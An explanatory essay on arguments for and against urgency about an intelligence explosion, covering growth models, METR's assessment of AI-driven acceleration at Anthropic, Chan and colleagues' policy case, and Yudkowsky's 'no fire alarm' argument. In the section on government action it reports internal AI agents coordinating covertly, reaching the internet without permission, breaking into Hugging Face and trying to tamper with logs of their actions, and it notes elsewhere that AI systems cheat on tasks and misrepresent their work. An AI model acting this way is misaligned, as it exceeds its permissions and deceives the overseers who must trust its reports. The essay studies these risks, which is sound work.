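# Arguments for and against urgency about the timing of an intelligence explosion

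## What an intelligence explosion is and what urgency about its timing means

An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Recursive self-improvement drives it: AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. The process could end in superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Writers often use "singularity" loosely for all of this. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the terms, defining the singularity as the hypothetical end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as the driver of that process.

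*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) recounts that the idea remained theoretical for more than half a century. Some companies now say their business is to build self-improving AI, so the dispute has moved towards when an explosion might come, how much warning people would get, and what they should do beforehand. Much of its vocabulary comes from two older texts.

### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good described the core of the idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur, ending in either Utopia or the extermination of the human race. Later writers mostly cite the fuller version in his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

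Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design even better ones, though Good left this repetition implicit, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that it would leave human intelligence far behind. He therefore thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

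The opening steps of Good's argument follow almost from the definition, but the repetition does not. A machine could outdo every human engineer, yet each improvement on its own design could still be harder than the one before, in which case the series would go on but slow down. Good gave no rates, so "unquestionably" is too strong. Much of the recent literature tries to supply the quantities that determine whether successive gains come faster or slower.

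### Vinge's version

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to "a kind of singularity" in a 1983 essay quoted in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He made the full case ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, of which only the first resembles Good's machine: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between humans and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

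Vinge's account centres on speed. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can run through possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster than humans would bring another speedup of that kind. They would also speed up the creation of still more intelligent machines, so each round would take less time than the last. This supplies part of what Good's argument lacks, but only by analogy, and Vinge acknowledged that he had only analogies for what would follow the event.

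Vinge also made claims about warning and control that still shape the debate. He thought the trigger would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers responsible. He expected attempts at prevention to fail, because automation confers such an advantage that any country banning it would only ensure that someone else got there first. He argued that the machine would not stay a docile tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought people could still influence the initial conditions, although it might not be clear how best to do so. He allowed that a runaway might never happen, because progress in hardware would level off if engineers could not automate the growing complexity of its design. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

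### The software feedback loop

Most current discussion concerns a narrower mechanism, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes as a loop. As AI systems become better and faster at AI research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. This can happen without any change in computing hardware. Tadepalli's test, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is whether the loop can sustain itself, with AI progress accelerating even when neither computing power nor the number of human researchers grows. Some version of the loop already operates, but people dispute how strong it is.

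Discussion focuses on software because a company can put an improved system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. The potential AI workforce is also very large. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that OpenAI can generate around ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a day, so that output could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading companies employ thousands. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, that more advanced systems might need far more computing power.

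This kind of feedback has long existed in chip design, where engineers use tools that run on better chips to design the next ones. Any difference lies in AI research automation, which is the share of AI development work done by AI systems instead of people. As that share rises, each software advance speeds up more of the research that produces the next.

Four frictions push the other way:

- Diminishing returns: once researchers have found the easy ideas, each further advance takes more labour, and additional researchers partly duplicate one another's work.
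- Compute: experiments use computing hardware, and a fixed stock of it can hold back progress however many researchers are waiting to run them (the supply of training data can do the same).
- Hard-to-automate tasks: if AI systems cannot do some part of the research, that part can set the pace for everything else.
- Slow processes: some steps simply take time, such as training runs, which can last three months or more.

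In finite systems, frictions usually slow runaway growth into an S-shaped curve well before it approaches infinity. Genewein and colleagues expect similar limits for AI, but they add that nobody knows at what point on the curve growth would start to slow.

### The growth equation

A single line captures the contest between the loop and diminishing returns:

rate of improvement = k × A^p

Here A is the capability of AI systems, k is a constant, and p is the growth exponent, which measures how strongly current capability feeds back into further improvement.

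When p equals 1, growth is exponential and A doubles at regular intervals. When p is below 1, A keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. With p at 0.5, the next three take about 17, 24 and 34 months. With p at 2, they take six months, three months and six weeks, and the infinite series of doublings would be over within two years. The curve for p at 2 therefore approaches a vertical line at the two-year mark, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

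Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes capability will become infinite. The model would break down first, perhaps at some ceiling on intelligence, though it might describe a long climb fairly well before then. Ord also shows that a singularity is impossible if each cycle of the loop takes some minimum time. But an explosion in the ordinary sense does not require a singularity, or even a p above 1. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

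The exponent p depends on two parameters from the economics of innovation. λ (lambda) measures how well extra research labour turns into extra progress, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With a fixed human workforce, p equals 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential. Once AI systems do all the research, the workforce grows in proportion to A, and p rises to 1 + λ − β. This is greater than 1 only if λ is larger than β.

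A second quantity, the returns to research effort (r), often causes confusion. It equals λ divided by β, which is roughly the number of times capability doubles when research effort doubles. If r is above 1, doubling the automated workforce more than doubles capability, which more than doubles the workforce, and progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues use r in this sense but count only increases in labour, with computing power held roughly constant. Counting every input would give a higher value. Ord uses r for the exponent called p here.

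Both r and p exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but they generally have different values. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, for example, r is 2 but p is only 1.3. A reader who mistook r for the exponent would expect each doubling to take half as long as the last, but in the model it takes about 81% as long. Published central estimates of r are above 1, with wide uncertainty.

It is also unclear whether A measures efficiency or intelligence. If it measures efficiency, the link to the workforce is straightforward, since a system that needs half the computing power can run in twice as many copies. If it measures intelligence, it is much harder to say how many additional researchers a given gain is worth. Chan and colleagues call their own assumption on this point potentially questionable. Ord says the efficiency version is really a model of a labour explosion, and he treats it as something like a lower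 bound because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### What "urgent" can mean

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a named milestone. Takeoff is the period between AI that can do most AI research and AI far beyond human ability. The two are easy to confuse. Someone could expect automated research in two years and then a slow takeoff lasting a decade, or nothing for forty years and then a fast takeoff lasting a month. In their long online debate in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in particular about whether generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, which is a question about takeoff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", which leaves open how long it will last.

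People who call an intelligence explosion urgent may be making any of three claims. One is that the explosion is near. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, wrote that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Another claim is that preparation will take longer than the warning period. The lead time of a protective measure is the time from the decision to adopt it until it works. If a safeguard has a lead time of five years and clear signs appear one year before the explosion, somebody has to start work four years before those signs appear, whether the explosion comes in 2028 or in 2060. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that societies may need years to put new laws, institutions and physical defences in place, so a government that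 waited for the dangerous capabilities to appear would finish too late.

The remaining claim is that people will permanently lose the chance to act. An explosion might leave AI systems that nobody can control, or a state or company that nobody can check, and people could not try again. Because this claim is about what can be undone afterwards, it could hold even if the warning were long. If it is false, preparing late would still do great harm, but people could repair some of the damage. Evidence against one of these claims may not weaken the others. Pushing a forecast back by ten years, for example, weakens the case that an explosion is near but has little bearing on lead times.

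People who agree that the matter is urgent can still disagree about what to do. Some want to prepare, which for Chan and colleagues means letting governments see how far companies have automated their research, developing ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and helping society adapt. Others want to slow down. After several hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. These approaches overlap, since the measures that Chan and colleagues want governments to consider include limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period.

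Urgency can also be a reason to hurry, as Good believed in 1965. The abstract of his paper opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

### Five positions

Some people think the explosion is near and that existing measurements are good enough to date it roughly. Others think nobody can know the date, and conclude that protective work has to start now because there will be no reliable warning. A more relaxed group expects frictions and the slow adoption of new technology to leave more time than the urgent warnings suggest. Near the far end of this group is the view, which Genewein and colleagues attribute to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that AI is a "normal technology" and societies can adapt to it without large disruptions. Advocates of speed want superintelligence sooner because delay postpones medical cures and other possible benefits.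 Some critics think the talk of urgency distorts priorities, and they may also distrust its source, as the news site Quartz did when it described one of Amodei's warnings as coming from "a podium built out of venture capital".

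## The case that the explosion is near and can roughly be dated

People who expect an intelligence explosion within a few years base their argument on measurements. They say that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building AI, that progress has sped up since they began doing it, and that anyone can extrapolate the trends. For a long time the second claim was the weakest. Companies published figures on how much code their models wrote, but outsiders could not tell whether that code made AI improve faster. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published an investigation of that question at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. That investigation is now the main evidence for an early date.

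### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, and spending on AI agents, and conducted about fifteen interviews with key Anthropic staff. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

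In the central estimate, METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured this on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI's index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, so that people can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

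METR's overall judgement is less precise than the interval. Its staff think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The unreleased models make it hard to explain the faster trend as a single jump. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express, so they add several data points to that trend. Zvi Mowshowitz, discussing the report in his newsletter thezvi, points out that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate.

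The estimated acceleration also depends on the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR says this may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the earlier figures were too low, 1.9 overstates the acceleration. So there is good evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but much weaker evidence that it has sped up by a factor of two.

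### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A trend can speed up without a feedback loop. The best score on the public index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, again driven by reasoning models. Researchers can evidently double the speed of progress by finding a better method, so the newer acceleration supports an early explosion only if it comes from AI systems doing research.

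METR thinks AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, and its staff guess the share is perhaps 80%. They think other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. They are confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster. Anthropic removed the passages containing most of the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, so readers can examine only the weaker evidence.

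Some of that evidence comes from informal polls of Anthropic's staff. Users of the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Such answers are hard to interpret. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May 2026, it objected that a staff survey offered little evidence about overall risk, because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty people have in estimating how much AI helps them.

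Code output is another clue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each of the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, a researcher's total output has more than doubled under every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about quality.

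People still direct the work. According to the Associated Press report carried by KSL, METR understood that AI could not yet make major advances in the central steps of training a model without human help. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it could soon. For now, the speedup comes mainly from people working with AI assistants, which those who expect an early explosion see as the stage before AI improves itself without human help.

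METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration, and found no sign that limits on algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiment compute or data would block further progress in the next twelve months. These limits overlap with those that would slow a software feedback loop, so the finding is relevant to whether the loop can keep going. But METR's staff are not confident in this finding, and their understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as they received more detailed information.

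### How far to trust the report

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

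Outsiders have to rely largely on METR's judgement. One reason to give it weight is that researchers are less likely to have talked themselves into a conclusion that surprised them. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But some caution is warranted because one member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic, though they declined it and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

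Even with every page public, the benchmark would remain a problem. The AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers someone can check, and AI companies can train models on such tasks more easily than on vague ones. Models also score near the ceiling on more and more of Anthropic's tests. METR's list of ways it could be wrong, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes both of the following:

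- The true acceleration could be lower if non-AI causes mattered more than METR thinks, or if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow and made a poor baseline.
- It could be higher if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if the index misses part of the models' real-world effect, as it sometimes has before.

METR's other publications that month supported the same conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder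 to measure.

### From doubled progress to a compounding loop

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. She argues in three steps that twice the progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work.

AI capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. METR found no faster growth in compute, so software has to account for all of the acceleration in capability. For the overall growth rate to double, software must now improve three times as fast if it used to supply half of the growth, or two and a half times as fast if it used to supply two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times as fast.

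Software improves when researchers run experiments, which take both labour and compute. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, in which case doubling the rate of discovery with the same compute takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. If labour counted for 70% instead of half, making discovery two and a half times faster would take less than four times the labour instead of more than six.

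Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more help each month just to keep up the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months they would need a gain of around ten times, though the figure could easily be half or twice that. She compares it to a time warp in which an Anthropic researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. Her estimate is close to the 12 times that staff reported, but the agreement is weak support because self-reports are so unreliable and her estimate is so uncertain.

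Cotra expects the gain to keep growing as the models improve, and her extrapolation to superintelligence within a year depends on that growth. But her last step also shows that progress accelerates further only if the help from AI grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. If it only keeps up, Anthropic's pace levels off at twice what it was.

### Turning a trend into a date

The most common way to date the next stages is to extrapolate AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months. Chan and colleagues report that the doubling time has been closer to three months since 2024. Extrapolating the faster trend, they expect that by mid-2028 AI systems will complete tasks that take a human expert several months,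 which would cover many AI research projects.

A few months' difference in the doubling time can move the date by years. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* starts from a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, at a 50% success rate. Reaching six working months, or roughly 1,000 hours, requires between six and seven more doublings. That would take about a year and a half if each doubling lasts three months, and almost four years if each lasts seven.

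Forecasting AI Futures also converted the rise in the capabilities index between Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview into time horizons, and got nearly three doublings in two months, to 87 hours. A jump that large from one model to the next does not establish a steady trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an update to METR's data in which horizons grew tenfold a year, predicts that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies will have less room to increase the share of compute they spend on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Even so, the post says the current rate suggests artificial general intelligence within about three years.

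Extending past time horizons in a straight line leaves out the feedback loop, which the AI Futures Project has tried to include. This research group, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 whose dates it has since revised. The model it published at the end of 2025 starts from the relation between time horizons and effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. It allows later doublings of the horizon to require smaller increases in effective compute than earlier ones. The modellers choose the horizon at which AI could take over all the coding at an AI company. As the simulated AI approaches that point, it speeds up experiments, so software improves faster and the horizon grows faster than it did in the past.

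Besides coding, research involves deciding which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them, a skill the group calls research taste. The group models this skill separately and assumes it improves as the AI does. The project's next major milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, is reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers than on the best human team working without AI. Because several inputs are uncertain, the modellers run the calculation many times with different values, which produces a range of dates.

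In November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A date that close requires the recent growth in capability to continue and skill on benchmark tasks to carry over to the messier work of choosing and interpreting experiments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that this skill does not carry over, citing data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. METR's findings are more favourable to the forecast. Mowshowitz estimates that the doubled pace at Anthropic is several months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario.

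A simpler way to estimate the date is to extrapolate the share of AI research that AI already does. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. He notes that this agrees with other methods. The agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, since many of these forecasts draw on the same models and the same kinds of task. Todd's projection also covers the easier part of the work. Claude could complete a quarter of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision while the most important parts of training still depended on people,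 and METR found in October that they did.

### What could happen after full automation

Predicting when research will be automated is not enough to date an intelligence explosion. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues made the fullest recent case that an explosion could follow that automation.

The paper has 22 co-authors, who put their names to the argument itself rather than to an open letter. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as the economist Anton Korinek and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Others work at AI companies, among them Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The company employees know more than outsiders about how far automation has gone. They also have a commercial interest in people believing that their products are powerful, although asking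 governments to inspect and constrain AI companies would be an unusual way to promote them.

Chan and colleagues think AI systems are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. At Anthropic, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026. AI systems have beaten human experts on a problem in AI safety research, and in some settings they predict better than people which research ideas will work. An automated pipeline produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. Chan and colleagues also expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work to be automated, because nearly all of it happens on computers, success is often easy to measure, and the companies have the data and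 a strong competitive reason to automate it.

They admit that AI systems still cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. They also admit that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days, and that systems with good benchmark results do not always make people more productive.

The argument then turns on the returns to research effort (r), which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate after full automation. Chan and colleagues take their estimates from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past growth in research labour with past gains in three subfields of AI. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible intervals are far wider:

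| Interval for r | Does it include values below 1? |
|---|---|
| 0.73 to 2.09 | Yes |
| 0.38 to 2.71 | Yes |
| 1.07 to 3.21 | No |

To see what the central estimates would imply, Chan and colleagues average the underlying parameters across the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 for how well extra labour turns into progress and β = 1.01 for how quickly ideas get harder to find. The difference, 0.39, determines how fast growth accelerates. Each time software quality doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

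For progress to become ten times faster, software quality has to double about 8.5 times. The authors start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate for gains from software alone, and add up nine doublings:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Roughly a year and a half after full automation, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If full automation came at the end of 2027, as in Todd's extrapolation, this tenfold pace would arrive around the middle of 2029.

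In this calculation, fairly ordinary-looking values could lead to a large effect, but only if software improves 512-fold (nine doublings) and r stays near its historical level throughout. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually because of physical and computational limits, but they do not know when. With a less favourable starting value, such as β at 1 and λ at 0.73 (near the bottom of one of the intervals), each doubling would take about 20% longer than the last and the acceleration would fade.

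The historical estimates could also be off in either direction. They come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some gains credited to better software may have come from more hardware. For example, transformers, the design behind most language models, help much more at large scale than at small scale. If more of the gains came from hardware, r would be lower when compute is roughly fixed. The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. They also assume that a more capable researcher is worth some number of ordinary ones, when a very good one may do things that no number of ordinary ones could. The equations come from industries that grow a few percent a year, and nobody has tested them at anything like the speed of an intelligence explosion.

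Limited compute could stop the process even if r is high. If useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited available data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. If small experiments predict well enough what will work at large scale, software alone might be enough. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. METR later found no significant bottleneck at Anthropic, which supports the case for an explosion, but the finding covers only the next twelve months, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

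### Why the authors want governments to act now

Chan and colleagues conclude that a coherent path to an explosion exists and fits the existing evidence, but they do not predict that one will happen. They thought AI's contribution had not yet reached the level needed to start one, though newer systems were probably getting close. They call for urgent action because of what a government would face if it waited and the path turned out to be real.

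One danger is that threats could move faster than defences. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to patients one at a time. These slow physical steps matter more the faster AI improves. In computer security, defence might keep pace with attack because both happen largely in software.

People could also lose control of the research. As humans do less of the work, they have fewer chances to notice a fault and gradually lose the expertise to fix it. Chan and colleagues point to an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents computer security tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with records of their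 actions. Agents that behaved this way while building their own successors could pass faults on to them.

Chan and colleagues also worry about unchecked power. Courts, legislatures, rival companies and rival states can check one another only while none of them is vastly smarter than the rest. A state that turned a modest lead in AI into a decisive military lead would escape those checks, and its rivals might strike early to prevent this. But Chan and colleagues allow that things could go better. AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before it became superhuman in general, physical experiments and supply chains might slow new technology, and AI could speed up safety research too.

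Chan and colleagues first propose ways to gather information, because most of the evidence needed to judge r, or to notice an explosion starting, exists only inside the companies. They want governments to consider standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms improve and how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. They also suggest placing auditors or government supervisors inside the companies, as inspectors are at nuclear plants. Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and decided afterwards what the public could read. Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. Under the proposed rules, the company would not make those decisions alone.

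## The case for acting now because the date cannot be known

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks nobody can predict the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher to within a few years, and he sees that as a reason to start work at once. The AI Futures Project thinks it can make such a prediction. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. He set out his argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), which is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of human intellectual work. He argues elsewhere that an intelligence explosion would follow soon after AGI.

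The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared humanity to children playing with a bomb, with little idea when it would go off. Yudkowsky later argued that there would be no clear warning that AGI was close. He was answering people who said AGI was too far off for anyone to do useful safety work yet, and who were in effect planning to wait for such a warning.

### What a fire alarm does

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, while students sitting with two actors who ignored it did so 10% of the time. The experimenters also tested eight groups of three real students. If each student had behaved like a student alone, someone would have reported the smoke in about 98% of groups, but five of the eight groups never reported it, even when it made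 them cough.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone stays outwardly calm while checking how the others react. Most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, yet it gets people to leave. He concludes that an alarm works mainly by creating common knowledge that leaving is now acceptable, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it.

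He thinks many people who feel too uncertain to act on AI are misreading that feeling. Suppose someone believes there is a 50% chance of AGI within a certain number of years, then imagines that everyone else shares this belief and agrees on what to do about it. If acting now feels much easier in the imagined case, doubt about the date wasn't holding them back.

### Why he expected no such event for AI

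The first impressive things AI does tend to be easier than people thought. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned something about AI, but also that a machine could play chess without general intelligence. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, more seriously because its methods were more general. Even so, nobody could say how many years usually pass between a champion Go program and AGI, because nobody had watched a thousand civilisations develop AI.

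Leading researchers had said they would be convinced AGI was near if they could see how to build it with current tools, if their own work stopped feeling difficult, or if an AI seemed impressively smart in conversation. Yudkowsky thought none of these would give useful warning. Companies pay frontier researchers to do difficult things, so their work will always feel difficult. Tools also improve so fast that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field could barely do with neural networks about five years earlier. A researcher who judges the distance to AGI by the effort needed today will therefore tend to overestimate it.

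Yudkowsky also doubted that confident claims that AGI was far off were based on any worked-out model. At a conference where prominent researchers agreed that it was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered, and one named a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences in which it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best result then was between 50 and 60%. Within months a new system reached about 70%, so the forecast still held when Yudkowsky wrote, but by a smaller margin.

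Yudkowsky's other example was a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Those asked about every occupation gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do them all within 121 years, while those asked about every task gave 44 years. He attributed the gap to people giving numbers they could not really estimate, under social pressure to sound sober. Readers of the essay pointed out that the people asked about occupations had first estimated when several particular jobs would be automated, and may have pushed their final answer back to stay consistent. The numbers are still unreliable, but they are poor evidence of social pressure.

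One part of Yudkowsky's essay has aged badly. He treated an AI that seemed smart in conversation as more or less AGI already, and he imagined sceptics shortly before AGI still pointing out that no AI could hold a sensible conversation or write a computer science paper. Language models did both while people still disagreed about how far away AGI was. Some of the warning signs appeared earlier than he expected, though people argued about what they meant, as he had predicted.

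### The surprised experts

Yudkowsky claims that important technologies very often seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the people closest to them. His best-known examples come from flight and nuclear physics.

| Person | What he said | When it happened | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright | In 1901, that powered flight was fifty years away | 1903 | 2 years |
| Enrico Fermi | In 1939, that a uranium chain reaction was 90% likely to be impossible | 1942 | 3 years |
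| Ernest Rutherford | In 1933, that power from atoms was "moonshine" | 1942 (chain reaction) | 9 years |

The Wright example is well sourced, because Wilbur himself admitted in a 1908 speech that he had once said people would not fly for fifty years. But he made the remark after a discouraging season of glider tests, so it may have reflected his mood more than a considered forecast. Yudkowsky has since given the figure as a thousand years, which is another reason not to rely on the exact number.

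Fermi's figure comes from a conversation that the physicist Leo Szilard later recalled. Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and when his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if they might die of it. Yudkowsky reports the estimate as 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible, which makes Fermi sound more dismissive than he was. Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi said in 1940 that net power from fission would be fifty years away, but he admits he lost the citation, so that remark should not count as evidence.

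Yudkowsky describes Rutherford as dismissing energy from fission, but nobody discovered fission until 1938. Rutherford was talking about bombarding atoms with particles one at a time, and he was right that this was a poor source of power. Nuclear power later came from a process he did not know about. The case supports Yudkowsky's point about judging the future by present tools, but the gap of nine years does not fit his claim about the last five years.

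These cases are famous because the experts were surprised. To show that this happens "very often", Yudkowsky would also have to count the technologies that experts thought were close but that took decades. AI may be one of them. In the MetaFilter discussion of *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a reader objected that people had been predicting AI within ten years since before the reader was born.

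Yudkowsky's narrower claim is easier to defend. He thinks people who do not see how to build something will call it distant whether it is near or far. If experts say "decades away" nine times out of ten in both situations, hearing them say it should not change anyone's estimate. Someone who gave a 5% chance to an early arrival should still give it 5%. The historical cases weaken confident claims that AGI is far away, but they provide no evidence that it is near.

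### Why waiting might not help

Yudkowsky distrusts plans to act once the evidence improves because of what he calls the law of continued failure. He thinks that when an institution is failing badly and obviously, one more shock will not make it competent. For example, a country careless enough to use nine-digit numbers as passwords to people's bank accounts will not fix the system after thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers.

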